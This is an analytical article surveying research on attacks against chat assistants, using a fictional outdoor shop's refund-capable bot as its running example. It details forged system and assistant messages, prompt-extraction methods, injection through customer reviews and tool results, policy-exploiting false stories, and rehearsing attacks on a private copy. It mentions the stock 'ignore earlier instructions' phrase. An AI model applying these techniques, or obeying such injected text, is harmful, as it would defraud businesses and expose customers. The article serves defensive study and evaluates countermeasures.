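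A controlled experiment made a fairer comparison by giving 11 models the same hostile instructions in a forged system message, a forged assistant message or an ordinary user message. Each model acted as a simulated shop assistant, which the researchers built from 35 product pages of a company that sells water bottles. The instructions were meant to make the model reveal its system prompt, write computer code, or misuse a tool by posting a suspicious link to a company's internal chat. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

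The table gives the average success rates when the system prompt told the model to refuse tasks outside its role.

| Models | Attacker's goal | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5 models) | Reveal the prompt | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| | Write code | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| | Misuse the tool | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| Anthropic (3 models) | Reveal the prompt | Not supported | 0% | 0% |
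| | Write code | Not supported | 33% | 0% |
| | Misuse the tool | Not supported | 90% | 40% |
| Google (3 models) | Reveal the prompt | Not supported | 97% | 0% |
| | Write code | Not supported | 70% | 0% |
| | Misuse the tool | Not supported | 100% | 100% |

Forging made the biggest difference where the models otherwise resisted completely. It made no difference in the Google models' tool test, because an ordinary user message already succeeded every time. The averages also combine very different results from individual models. GPT-4.1 revealed its prompt in all ten runs with a forged system message, while o4-mini never did.

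Stricter prompts helped against some attacks. When the prompt had no firm rule against unrelated tasks, a forged system message got the OpenAI models to write code 98% of the time, compared with 24% when the prompt specifically banned coding. But stricter prompts did not protect the tool. Attacks on it succeeded 30% of the time with the loosest prompt and 60% with the strictest, which suggests that a tool needs its own protections.

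The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But training a model to rank system messages above user messages won't solve the problem on its own, because a forged system message gets the same high rank. Kaya and colleagues point out that changing a single token, the role label, can give an attacker's instructions the developer's authority.

In the experiment, the Anthropic and Google models accepted only one system message, at the start of the conversation, and requests containing another usually produced an error. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* now describes how to add system messages later in a conversation with Claude on Amazon's cloud service. A server that forwards conversation history from the browser without checking it may therefore pass on forged system messages that the provider would previously have rejected.

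### What vendors changed

Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the developers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin, used by about half of the 8,000 affected sites, had moved the message history to its server and written stricter prompts. The developer of the second most popular kept accepting altered histories because some customers' workflows depended on them, but made the plugin log a warning when it detected one. The researchers report no fix from the others.

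The flaw also affected programming libraries. Aikido, a security company, reported that every version of Vercel's AI SDK before 6.0.170 accepted system messages within the conversation without warning. An application that forwarded a visitor's messages to this JavaScript library for building AI applications could let the visitor add instructions. The corrected version warns the developer by default. A later release, *ai@6.0.188*, gives the library's agent component the same setting and rejects these messages unless the developer allows them. Neither change prevents someone from forging assistant messages.

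Eurostar, the train operator, protected only part of its chatbot's conversations against tampering. The chatbot's server attached a cryptographic signature to messages that had passed a content check. The server received the whole conversation with each new message but verified only the latest message's signature, according to *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025). A tester from the security company Pen Test Partners could therefore send a harmless new message and alter the earlier ones. He got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of its model.

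People disagree about how serious this was. The developer mldangelo, who works on a tool for testing language models, argues that most of the reported problems weren't vulnerabilities because the tester showed no real harm and crossed no security boundary. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that Eurostar had not connected the chatbot to its customer database, which supports part of this argument. The tester accepted that he had not exposed other customers' data and was more concerned about what would happen once the chatbot could handle such data. The same flaw would matter much more at Fernhill, where the assistant can request refunds.

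### Browser values inside a server's prompt

A server can keep its prompt and history to itself and still let visitors write part of the prompt. Suppose Fernhill lets customers choose a persona for the assistant from a menu, and the server adds their choice to the system prompt:

```js
const prompt = basePrompt + " Speak like a " + req.body.persona + ".";
```

The menu offers only "mountain guide" and "shop assistant", but a visitor can edit the request and replace the persona with a paragraph of instructions, which the server will insert into its most trusted message. GitHub's *System prompt injection*, a page about a rule in the company's code-scanning tool, describes this flaw and rates its severity at 7.8.

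The simplest fix is an allow-list, a fixed list of permitted values that the server checks before it builds the prompt:

```js
const personas = ["mountain guide", "shop assistant"];
if (!personas.includes(req.body.persona)) {
  return res.status(400).json({ error: "Unknown persona" });
}
```

Now a visitor can choose between two phrases that Fernhill wrote, and the server rejects anything else. The check has to run on the server because a visitor can bypass any check that runs in the browser.

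An allow-list doesn't work for values the developer can't predict, such as a customer's description of a camping trip. GitHub recommends putting such text in a message with the user role. The model may still follow instructions hidden in the text, as the tool test with Google's models showed, but those instructions no longer have the system prompt's authority. The same advice applies to tool definitions, because a visitor whose words the server inserts into a tool's description can influence when and how the model uses that tool.

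### Customer reviews as instructions

A visitor can also change what the model is told by posting on the website. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied, 15 could collect text from the site's pages so that the chatbot could answer questions about it. These plugins collected all the visible text, including customers' reviews, and seven of them put it in a system message. A malicious review could therefore enter other customers' conversations with the same authority as the developer's instructions, which is a form of indirect prompt injection.

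The researchers checked whether this could happen on real sites without attacking them. They picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin and asked the shops' chatbots about complaints in existing customer reviews. Thirteen chatbots gave specific details, which showed that the reviews were reaching the model.

In their simulated shop, the researchers then posted a review telling the assistant to search the web for a competitor's bottles and show the results. The attack succeeded if an innocent customer asked about a product and got the competitor's links. With the prompt that told the model to stay within its role, the attack succeeded 35% of the time when the software added the review to the end of the system prompt and 6% when it put the review in a tool message. On o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack worked nine times out of ten when the review was in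 the system prompt. Tagging the collected text as data helped some models, though not consistently.

The researchers also tried two defences. The first, a program, uses a language model to find the parts of a page that contain customers' posts, so that a site owner can leave them out. On ten real shops, it found the right sections and wrongly flagged only one other section. The second defence rewrites the tools' instructions to include explicit rules against misuse, and it reduced attack success by 40% to 75%. The conference's reviewers said it was unclear how well either would work against attackers who adapted to it. The researchers had reported the problem to the developers of the two most popular plugins, but neither had acted on it by the time of the paper.

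## How does knowing the prompt help someone design an attack?

A customer who has read Fernhill's prompt but cannot change it still has to type messages into the chat window like everyone else, but now knows which requests the model should refuse, what might make it agree, and what it can do once it agrees. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) also says that leaked prompts in general are valuable to an attacker for the information they contain, such as a secret, a policy or the way an application uses its tools, though their wording may be harmless.

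### What each part of a prompt gives away

A refusal rule shows an attacker what the developer wants to prevent, and an exception to the rule shows them what to claim. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that answers in detail once a user has established an "educational context". Anyone who knows this can supply the context. The paper also reports a real exception in Claude Code's prompt, which allows help with authorised security testing but not with destructive techniques. A model usually can't verify authorisation from the conversation alone, so a convincing story may be enough.

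Some prompts list phrases that the model should treat as signs of an attack. If Fernhill told its assistant to refuse any message that mentions a "manager override", a customer who had read this could describe the same approval in other words. Zheng and colleagues had no such list, but they found that search assistants such as Perplexity, which resisted direct questions about their instructions, revealed more when the questions avoided trigger words such as "system prompt". An attacker can find trigger words by trial and error, so reading the list mainly saves time.

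Tool definitions show what the assistant can do. A simplified definition of Fernhill's refund tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pays a refund to the card used for the order.",
  "parameters": { "order_id": "string", "amount": "number" }
}
```

An attacker who reads the refund function's definition learns that a request needs only an order number and an amount, with no approval code. They also learn that the money goes back to the original card, so there is little point in using a stranger's order number. The definition doesn't include the function's code, which may reject refunds over $200.

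*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used a leaked tool name. The target was Browser Use, an AI agent that operates a web browser. Because the researchers knew that the agent had a tool called `open_tab`, they could use text on a page it visited to direct the agent to another page of their choice.

Prompts can also reveal the steps of a procedure. Li and colleagues include a prompt that instructs a warehouse's stock assistant to predict demand if fewer than ten units remain and to reorder if demand looks high. A dishonest supplier who read it would know that faking high demand could trigger a reorder only when stock is below ten units.

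Many developers use tags or headings to separate the policy from the customer's message. An attacker who knows them can write a message that appears to end the customer's section and start new policy. If other software acts on a particular field in the reply, the attacker can also learn which field to influence from the prompt's formatting instructions.

A role description usually gives an attacker little that the website doesn't already show, though names can help slightly. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), using the correct names of the user and the model raised the attack's success rate of roughly 13% by about 4 percentage points, while using a wrong name lowered it by 1.6 points.

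Example records can reveal more. A sample order in Fernhill's prompt would show what order numbers look like and how staff word their notes, which would help someone invent a plausible order. If the developer copied the sample from a real order, the prompt would also expose a customer's data directly.

Fernhill's actual prompt has no phrase list or example records, but most of its lines are still of some use:

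| Line of the prompt | What an attacker learns | Attack it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| "You are the customer assistant of Fernhill Outdoor..." | Almost nothing new | Hardly any |
| "Answer questions about products, deliveries and returns." | The topics the assistant should help with | Presenting a forbidden question as a delivery question |
| "Be brief and polite." | The style of genuine replies | Forging an assistant message that looks real |
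| "You may approve refunds of up to $200 without review." | The exact limit, and that the prompt sets no limit on the number of refunds | Splitting a large refund into smaller ones |
| "Pass larger requests to a member of staff." | That staff can approve more, outside the chat | Claiming that staff have already approved a refund |
| "Never discuss the orders of other customers." | That the assistant may have access to those orders, with no instructions for checking identity | Posing as the customer who placed an order |
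| "To pay a refund, call the tool issue_refund(order_id, amount)." | The tool's name and parameters | Naming the tool in text that the model will read, such as a delivery note |

These are only ideas for attacks, and the prompt alone doesn't show which of them would work.

### Rehearsing on a copy

With the prompt, an attacker can test these ideas on their own copy of the assistant instead of in Fernhill's chat, where the shop might log every failed attempt and may limit how many messages a visitor can send. To build the copy, they send Fernhill's prompt and tool definition to the same model through their own account, and write a substitute for `issue_refund` that records each request without paying anyone. Fernhill never sees these conversations, though the model provider may, unless the attacker can run the model on their own machine.

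Li and colleagues describe the goal as a "white-box proxy" for the original service, meaning a copy whose inner workings the attacker can examine. A customer in the real chat sees only the assistant's final reply, but an attacker using the copy also sees whether the model requested a refund and for how much. They can therefore tell an attempt that almost worked from one the model refused outright.

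Rehearsal is useful because a model may respond differently each time it receives the same message. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, measured how much repeated attempts help. They had a language model play a dishonest customer of a simulated airline and make each of 20 forbidden requests four times. If an attack succeeds in c of n runs, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen runs is a success is:

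```txt
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An attack that worked in one run out of four therefore has a 25% chance of success with one attempt and 50% with two. When GPT-4o played both the customer and the airline's assistant, the average success rate rose from 70% with one attempt to 85% with four. These attempts were all on the target itself. An attacker with a copy of the target can test different wordings in private and use only the most reliable one on the real shop.

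A prompt taken from a bundle is especially useful for this because it is exact. Prompt extraction often produces a paraphrase, which can make the copy behave differently. Li and colleagues tested this on six agents that operate phones, computers and web browsers. With most extraction methods, the copy wrote text similar to the original agent's but rarely chose the same actions.

The copy also needs the right model, and a relay may choose the model on the server without revealing it to the browser. An attack developed on one model may not work on another. Zheng and colleagues tested PLeak, an extraction method that develops its questions on a substitute model. They scored the similarity between the recovered prompt and the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. PLeak scored 0.77 on DeepSeek V3 but only 0.45 on GPT-4o. The substitute model probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because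 handwritten questions also did worse on GPT-4o, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.95 on DeepSeek V3.

Even with the exact prompt and the right model, the attacker's copy doesn't reproduce what happens on Fernhill's server. The server may filter messages before they reach the model. It may add order records to the conversation, which the attacker would have to invent. The real refund function may check who is logged in and how much they paid. An attack that works every time on the copy could fail on the first real attempt. But if Fernhill's server only adds a key and relays messages, and the refund function has no checks of its own, the copy will be close to the real system.

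### Why tailored wording may work better

An attacker who knows the prompt can try to satisfy an exception it contains. Nakash and colleagues built an attack system, CRAFT, that does this with four components. The first reads an airline's policy and picks out the rules relevant to a request. The second plans a false story, the third lists true facts to leave out, and the fourth conducts the conversation.

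Suppose a passenger wants to cancel a ticket that isn't eligible for cancellation. CRAFT might have them claim that they bought insurance or that the airline cancelled the flight. It would also have them avoid mentioning that they have a basic economy ticket or have changed their plans. The passenger is asking the assistant to apply a rule to false facts, not to break one, so training the model to follow its policy more strictly won't stop this if it accepts the passenger's claims without checking them.

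CRAFT did much worse in a simulated shop, where a simpler rule required the assistant to authenticate customers before any sensitive action. It succeeded in 2.5% of attempts against GPT-4o and 32% against Qwen2.5-70B. The shop and airline tasks differ in other ways, so the results don't prove that the exceptions made the airline easier to attack.

Attackers can also imitate the style of trusted instructions. As Ye and colleagues found, a passage's style can outweigh its role marker inside a model, so text that uses the prompt's own tags and vocabulary may have more authority than an ordinary message. Attacks on coding tools show that it also helps when planted text matches its surroundings. In *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), researchers hid instructions in files that AI coding editors read. The attacks worked 17 to 19 times out of 20 whatever the developer had asked the editor to do, and the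 researchers attributed this to framing that made the instructions seem to belong there. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a GitHub attack in which the planted text looked like an ordinary report of a software problem.

An attacker can often guess what a normal file or report looks like without seeing the system prompt, so these cases are better evidence that imitation helps than that knowing the prompt does. Obvious attack phrases can even backfire. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) reports that, in the one system tested, adding a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions made an attack less effective on average. Most cases barely changed, but in a few the attack became much less effective.

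An attacker can also set one instruction against another. The idea comes from *Jailbroken* by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), which gave two explanations for why safety training fails. In the first, competing objectives, a model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to refuse. In the second, mismatched generalisation, a model can process a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, but its safety training didn't teach it to refuse requests in that form. Zheng and colleagues use both explanations to classify their own techniques.

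Competing objectives can also arise inside a system prompt. Suppose someone is expecting a tent as a gift and asks Fernhill's assistant when it will arrive. The assistant is instructed to answer questions about deliveries but not to discuss other customers' orders, and this order was placed by another customer. The prompt has no rule for which instruction takes priority. Someone who has read both instructions can deliberately write a request that puts them in conflict, while someone who hasn't would have to find the conflict by chance.

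Instruction-hierarchy training is meant to settle conflicts between the system prompt and the user, so it doesn't directly address this problem, where both instructions are in the system prompt and have the same rank. Even for conflicts with the user, the results are mixed. Nakash and colleagues told the airline's assistant that its policy overrode everything else and put tags around the policy, but this didn't reliably prevent violations. Reminding the assistant of the relevant rules before each reply worked better, though CRAFT still succeeded more than 80% of the time if it had four attempts.

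Other experiments suggest why a written order of priority isn't enough. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that when the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, although its internal state indicated which instruction it would follow. Adjusting that state raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. They tested only four conflicts, about matters such as format and style, so the result may not apply to safety rules.

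The models that developers use to judge answers may contribute to the problem. According to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), these judges tend to prefer answers that obey the user and violate the system prompt. On a set of examples with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A model trained on their scores could learn to put the user's instructions above the system prompt.

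McCauley and colleagues treat prompt injection, prompt extraction and jailbreaks as failures of the instruction hierarchy when they lead a model to violate higher-ranking instructions. Ranking instructions protects less well against CRAFT's false stories, because the passenger's message doesn't openly contradict the policy.

### Could an attacker learn as much by chatting?

OWASP notes that users can work out many rules from an application's behaviour, so an attacker may learn little more from reading the prompt. A Fernhill customer could find the refund limit by asking for different amounts, or the assistant might explain it when refusing a request. The shop may also publish much of its policy on its website.

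The best evidence for this view comes from attackers who never see the rules. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online shop whose assistant had a written policy and 33 tools. The attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no information about the policy or the tools and could only chat with the assistant. In one scenario, it tried to get a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, which the policy prohibited without prior approval. It had a cover story and a set of persuasion tactics, and it changed its approach when the assistant resisted.

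The assistants failed in 39% of cases on average, ranging from 28% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% with Mistral-Large-3 across six models. The average was about 20% when the same attacker had the goal and the relevant facts but no prepared tactics. In another version, the attacker first made an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation, and the average rose from 39% to 56%. Prepared tactics and an earlier legitimate request therefore helped the attacker considerably without any access to the prompt.

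These figures overstate how often the attacker succeeded, because an assistant was also counted as failing if it resisted the attack but didn't complete a permitted alternative, such as a refund to an existing gift card. The researchers also gave the attacker help that a stranger wouldn't have: a prohibited goal and tactics designed for that scenario. Most importantly, they didn't test an attacker who could read the policy, so the experiment can't show how much reading it would have helped.

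Nakash and colleagues found that removing the policy analysis from their attacker made the attack less successful, but removing the component that planned the false story reduced success even more.

Reading the prompt also shows what is missing from it, which is hard to learn by chatting. A customer who reads Fernhill's prompt can see that it doesn't limit the number of refunds. To discover this in the chat, they would have to keep requesting refunds on real orders, and the shop might notice. Still, Fernhill's prompt is a few sentences long, so a patient customer could work out most of its rules by chatting. Reading the prompt helps more when it is long, because long prompts can contain conditions that an ordinary user never triggers. The five Claude Code prompts that Zheng and colleagues recovered had 6,973 tokens in total.

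### Developers' rules and trained refusals

Knowing the prompt helps an attacker most against rules that exist only in the prompt, such as Fernhill's $200 limit. Trained refusals, such as declining to help build a weapon, don't depend on the prompt, so an attacker can look for a jailbreak using the model on its own, without copying the shop's assistant.

Jailbreaks designed to overcome a model's trained refusals may also do little against a developer's rules. Nakash and colleagues tried "Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak, on the airline's assistant. It succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer who made the same requests without a special strategy. With only 80 attempts of each kind, a gap of six successes is too small to show that the jailbreak lowered the success rate, but there is no sign that it helped.

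A prompt's rules can overlap with the model's training. Of the 46 prompts that Zheng and colleagues analysed, 83% prohibited illegal activity, 46% prohibited malware or cyberattacks, and 37% prohibited fraud or impersonation. These figures are approximate because many of the recovered prompts were paraphrases. If a prompt doesn't mention malware, the model may still refuse to write it because of its training. An exception in the prompt is more useful to an attacker than an omission, because it may make the model allow something it would otherwise refuse. Claude Code's exception for authorised security testing could have this effect.

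According to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), system prompts affect how readily a model refuses requests in general more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, an attacker who reads the prompt may learn how cautious the developer wanted the model to be, but not which harmful requests it will fail to recognise.

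## How much does knowing the prompt raise the success of attacks?

Li and colleagues have reported the largest increase from knowing a whole system prompt. Their attacks on chatbots succeeded 13% of the time without the prompt and up to 77% of the time with an extracted copy. But they worded the two attacks differently, which may explain part of the increase. Other experiments isolate the effect of knowledge better, though most test knowledge of something much smaller than a whole prompt, such as a name.

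### Extracting 150 prompts

Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o each of 150 system prompts, then tried to recover the prompt by questioning the resulting chatbot. The prompts had five levels of complexity. The simplest only described a persona and were about 100 tokens long. Higher levels added output formats, tools and multi-step procedures. The fourth level, at about 600 tokens, also had defences against extraction. The fifth consisted of real prompts from commercial services, which could be 4,000 tokens or longer.

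Their extraction method, ExtraHerO, starts from a template with blanks for the usual parts of a prompt, such as the role, workflow, tools and output format. One language model writes a question for the chatbot. Another uses the answer to update a draft of the prompt and describes what still seems to be missing, which guides the next question. ExtraHerO then goes through the full draft part by part, using what the chatbot has already revealed to ask for more.

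ExtraHerO also measures how much each round adds:

```txt
gain = new words in the draft / words in the previous draft
```

ExtraHerO ends the extraction if the gain stays low and the description of what is missing stops changing. If the description stops changing but the draft keeps gaining many new words, the chatbot is probably inventing content, so ExtraHerO tries a different line of questioning.

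The drafts were hard to judge because a draft can share many words with the true prompt and still be wrong. In the researchers' example, the true prompt instructed an agent to use a calendar. A version that instructed it to refuse scored 59 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while an accurate paraphrase scored 2.5. The researchers therefore had a language model list each prompt's structural keywords, such as tool names, specialist terms and rules, and calculated what share of them appeared in the draft. ExtraHerO recovered 31% of the keywords on average, compared with 20% for the best of five earlier methods.

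More complex prompts were harder to extract. The scores of a simple existing attack fell steadily from the first level to the fifth. The longer prompts also had more structure and sometimes defences, so the test doesn't show how much length matters by itself. Someone who finds the prompt in a browser bundle avoids this difficulty, because copying 4,000 tokens takes no more work than copying 100.

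### Adding the prompt to an attack

The researchers then tried to make each chatbot print a particular phrase, with and without the help of an extracted prompt. They call the benefit "adversarial utility":

```txt
adversarial utility = success rate with the extracted prompt
                      − success rate without it
```

The table compares the results for each extraction method. The numbers of successes are calculated from the percentages, assuming one attack on each of the 150 chatbots.

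| Source of the prompt in the attack | Structural keywords recovered | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | None | 13.33% (20) |
| output2prompt, which infers the prompt from ordinary answers | 0.34% | 40.67% (61) |
| PRSA, which infers it from features such as tone and style | 4.79% | 52.67% (79) |
| Direct questions | 16.53% | 54.00% (81) |
| RememberTheStart, which asks the model to continue from the prompt's opening | 19.96% | 66.67% (100) |
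| T-GPS, which repeatedly revises a draft | 10.38% | 70.67% (106) |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% (115) |

The adversarial utility therefore ranges from 27 to 63 percentage points, which is far too large to be chance. The study also contains two much smaller figures. The text gives the improvement for the weakest method as 6.67%, which doesn't match the table, and this error remains in the version of 4 November 2026. The 6.0% given for chatbots in the abstract is ExtraHerO's lead over T-GPS, the best earlier extraction method, not the benefit of having a prompt.

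The study did not test attacks that used the exact prompt, which a visitor to Fernhill's website would have. The exact text might work better than ExtraHerO's drafts, or it might add nothing.

### What else changed

Without the prompt, the attacker told the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and print a phrase announcing that someone had hacked it. With the prompt, the attacker asked the chatbot to say the phrase to confirm that it had received the text that followed, then supplied the extracted prompt. This second version had no command to ignore anything.

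A chatbot that refuses the first request might agree to the second regardless of the text that follows it. A command to ignore earlier instructions can also backfire, as it did in the *Decision Hijacking* experiment. The researchers don't report testing the second wording with an unrelated prompt, such as a maths tutor's prompt sent to a warehouse assistant, to check whether the wording itself affected the result.

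The output2prompt results are the nearest substitute. Output2prompt's drafts contained almost none of the structural keywords, yet the success rate tripled. Li and colleagues suggest that an attack needs only the prompt's most important constraints and can succeed despite errors in the rest. This explanation doesn't fit output2prompt well, because the keywords include behavioural constraints and its drafts missed nearly all of them. The drafts may still have helped by matching the chatbot's general subject, or the new wording may account for most of the increase.

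All six extraction methods used the same request, so comparing them avoids the wording problem. Success rose from 41% with the worst drafts to 77% with the best, and drafts with more of the keywords generally did better. This is the study's best evidence that the content of a prompt matters. Still, T-GPS beat two methods that recovered more keywords, and the drafts also differed in style. ExtraHerO's drafts looked like real system prompts, while output2prompt's could read like product descriptions.

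The attacker's goal limits how far the results apply to a shop. A chatbot that repeats a harmless phrase on request may not have broken any of its rules, whereas paying a $500 refund clearly breaks Fernhill's. Harmless goals are still useful in research, because a model might refuse a dangerous action after recognising the danger, even if it would otherwise obey the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had attackers aim for random, mostly harmless tool calls. These calls were unrelated to what the user had asked for, so any success meant that the model had followed the attacker instead of the user.

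In the chatbot test, the researchers pasted the prompt into the attack, but nobody looked through it for an exception to exploit or a missing limit. The results therefore don't measure the benefit of reading Fernhill's rules and planning around them.

### Can a line in the prompt reduce the risk?

Li and colleagues tested a simple defence, an instruction in the system prompt to ignore all requests to reveal it. ExtraHerO's keyword score fell from 50% to 15%, but its drafts stayed fairly close to the original in overall meaning, with the similarity score falling from 81% to 73%. The starting keyword score was only 31% in the main experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

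The defence had no such effect on output2prompt and PRSA, whose keyword scores were already low and rose slightly. Both methods work from the chatbot's ordinary answers and don't need it to disclose anything openly. None of the extraction methods had been adapted to the defence, so an attacker who adapted one might do better.

The researchers didn't repeat the phrase-printing attack with the poorer drafts. But even drafts with almost no keywords had tripled its success rate, so a defence that makes extraction less accurate won't necessarily make later attacks less successful.

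### Agents that operate a screen

The six agents in the same study work by looking at the screen. To extract their prompts, the researchers displayed questions on a web page and had each agent type its answers into a text field. ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77% of the structural keywords, depending on the agent. The five earlier methods recovered none in 24 of 30 cases. ExtraHerO did worst on SeeAct, an agent with unusually long tool descriptions.

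The attack on these agents was meant to make them abandon the user's task. When the attacker didn't have the system prompt, the page contained text telling the agent to ignore its instructions and finish immediately. When the attacker had the prompt, another language model used the extracted text to pick an action that would end the task, and the page included an instruction to take that action.

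This is a fairer comparison than the chatbot test, because both versions began with the same command to ignore earlier instructions. It is also closer to how a real attacker might use a prompt, which is to find the name of a useful tool. But an attacker could guess a likely name, such as `finish` or `stop`, without reading the prompt, and the researchers didn't test that.

The success rates appear only in a chart. Li and colleagues describe the overall improvement as large but also report that success fell for Browser Use, so an incomplete prompt may sometimes mislead the attacker. The abstract gives an average improvement of 30.5% for agents, but like the chatbot figure, this probably compares ExtraHerO with earlier extraction methods rather than measuring the benefit of having a prompt.

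Attacks on coding agents can do more damage. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, recovered hidden prompts and tool descriptions from six products, including Cursor and Claude Code, and used them to tailor attacks that ran commands on the user's computer. The attacks worked on all six products and succeeded more often than earlier ones. But the new attacks also placed the malicious instructions differently, in the output of a tool that the attacker controlled, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the recovered prompts.

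### A stolen prompt in 2023

An older study did include a test that withheld the prompt from the attacker. In *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tricked GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could process images, into revealing its system prompt. They then gave the prompt to another copy of the model and asked it to find weaknesses and write a jailbreak. If the jailbreak failed, this copy received the target's reply and tried again.

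The goal was to get GPT-4V to name the people in 100 photographs of public figures, a task OpenAI had designed it to refuse. Asking directly never worked, and neither did a jailbreak that combined two standard tricks. In English, the jailbreaks based on the stolen prompt got a name 59% of the time and the correct name 52% of the time. Translated versions succeeded 5% of the time in Chinese and never in Thai.

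Manual editing raised the English success rate to 99%, but this isn't good evidence for the value of knowing the prompt, because the edits also added other techniques, including invented scenarios. One edited jailbreak that the researchers print uses a story about an animation competition and contains nothing that obviously comes from a system prompt, so an attacker could have thought of it without reading one.

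The test without the prompt is more relevant. With the prompt, the attacking model produced a working jailbreak within two rounds 27% of the time, although another part of the paper gives 39%. Without it, the model produced none. The researchers don't say how many times they tried without the prompt, so this result is hard to interpret. If the true chance of success was 27% either way, five tries would all fail about 21% of the time (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21), and ten would all fail about 4% of the time.

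Wu and colleagues also found that a paraphrase of the prompt could produce a working jailbreak, which suggests that an attacker may need only the prompt's meaning. This fits the later chatbot results, where imperfect drafts were still useful.

The study's percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would respond, because the researchers finished their tests before 20 October 2023 and companies have since introduced instruction-hierarchy training. According to Kurakin and colleagues, prompt injections with a fixed text no longer succeeded on leading models by mid-2025, although jailbreaks are a different kind of attack.

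### Changing one detail at a time

A cleaner way to measure the value of knowledge is to keep the attack the same and change one detail. The experiment with names in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* did this on a simulated banking assistant that used GPT-4o. The attack was a message that claimed to come from the user and addressed the model:

| Names in the message | Success rate |
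|---|---|
| No names, only "the user" and "the model" | 12.69% |
| Wrong name for the user | 11.1% |
| Wrong name for the model | 11.1% |
| Correct name for the model | 14.25% |
| Correct name for the user | 15.8% |
| Both names correct | 16.79% |

The pattern makes sense, but the differences are small. The test suite pairs 16 user tasks with 9 attacks, for 144 combinations. If the researchers ran each combination once, using two correct names produced about six more successes, and using a wrong name produced about two fewer. Names are also only a small part of what a system prompt can contain, so reading a whole prompt could raise the success rate by more than the 4.1 points gained from names.

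Knowing the right format can matter much more. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) hid instructions in the results that tools returned to AI agents, either as plain text or inside the markers from the model's chat template. Across six open-weight models, the markers raised the average success rate from 5% to 32% on one set of tests and from 15% to 46% on another. The effect depended heavily on the model. On the second set, the success rate rose from 0% to 57% against GLM-4.5 but barely changed against Grok-2.

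They also tried templates from other models as wrong guesses. The attack worked more often when the template was more similar to the target's own. This is good evidence that accurate knowledge helps, but the knowledge tested was of the model's chat template, which is public for open-weight models. Reading Fernhill's bundle would reveal the developer's prompt but usually not the template.

A bundle may reveal the names of an agent's tools, but one variation of the attack clearly didn't depend on them. Chang and colleagues added text that imitated the start of a tool call. In one set of tests, the text named the agent's actual tools, and success rose by an average of 7 percentage points across the five models tested. In the other set, it referred only to "certain tools", and success rose by 9 points. The two sets contain different tasks, so they can't show that names are useless.

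In some applications, a single detail of the prompt can decide whether a defence works. Suppose Fernhill's server puts a secret separator, a string of unusual characters, before and after each customer's message. An attacker who knows the separator can fake the end of their message. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes choosing the separator at random from a list for each request. If the list has n separators, and an attack with the wrong one succeeds with probability p, an attacker who picks one at random succeeds with a probability of about:

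```txt
1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p
```

With 50 separators and a p of 2%, the attacker's chance of success is about 4%. The formula assumes that an attacker with the correct separator always gets through, so knowing it would raise the chance to 100%. This is a theoretical limit, not a measured result, but it shows that how much knowing a prompt helps an attacker depends on what the developer relies on it to hide. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) considers an attacker who gets a separator from one of the model's answers and reuses it. It proposes generating a new separator for every request, so that old ones no longer work.

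### Resistant models and stronger attackers

An attacker who can see the full conversation may still fail against a resistant model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack agents based on 13 models. Participants could see the full conversation, but only about 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. They also had to meet conditions for concealing the attack, which made success harder. Nobody competed without seeing the conversation, so the results don't show how much seeing it helped.

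An attack's success can depend heavily on the attacker's skill. Kurakin and colleagues built an automated attacker from teams of AI agents that try attacks on the target, observe its responses, and share notes and their best attempts. They tested it on 100 simulated tasks against targets including four versions of Google's Gemini and several open-weight models. Every target became considerably less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack. The strongest attackers succeeded even against models that had done well in public tests.

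How much a prompt helps may depend on the attacker's skill. A strong attacker with plenty of attempts may discover by trial and error what a weaker one would have to read, so the prompt might help the strong attacker less. But a strong attacker may also be better at spotting a useful exception or gap in it. The existing experiments don't show which effect is larger. They do show that comparing a skilled attacker who has the prompt with a weak attacker who doesn't would give little evidence of how much the prompt itself helps.

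### A test that would isolate the effect

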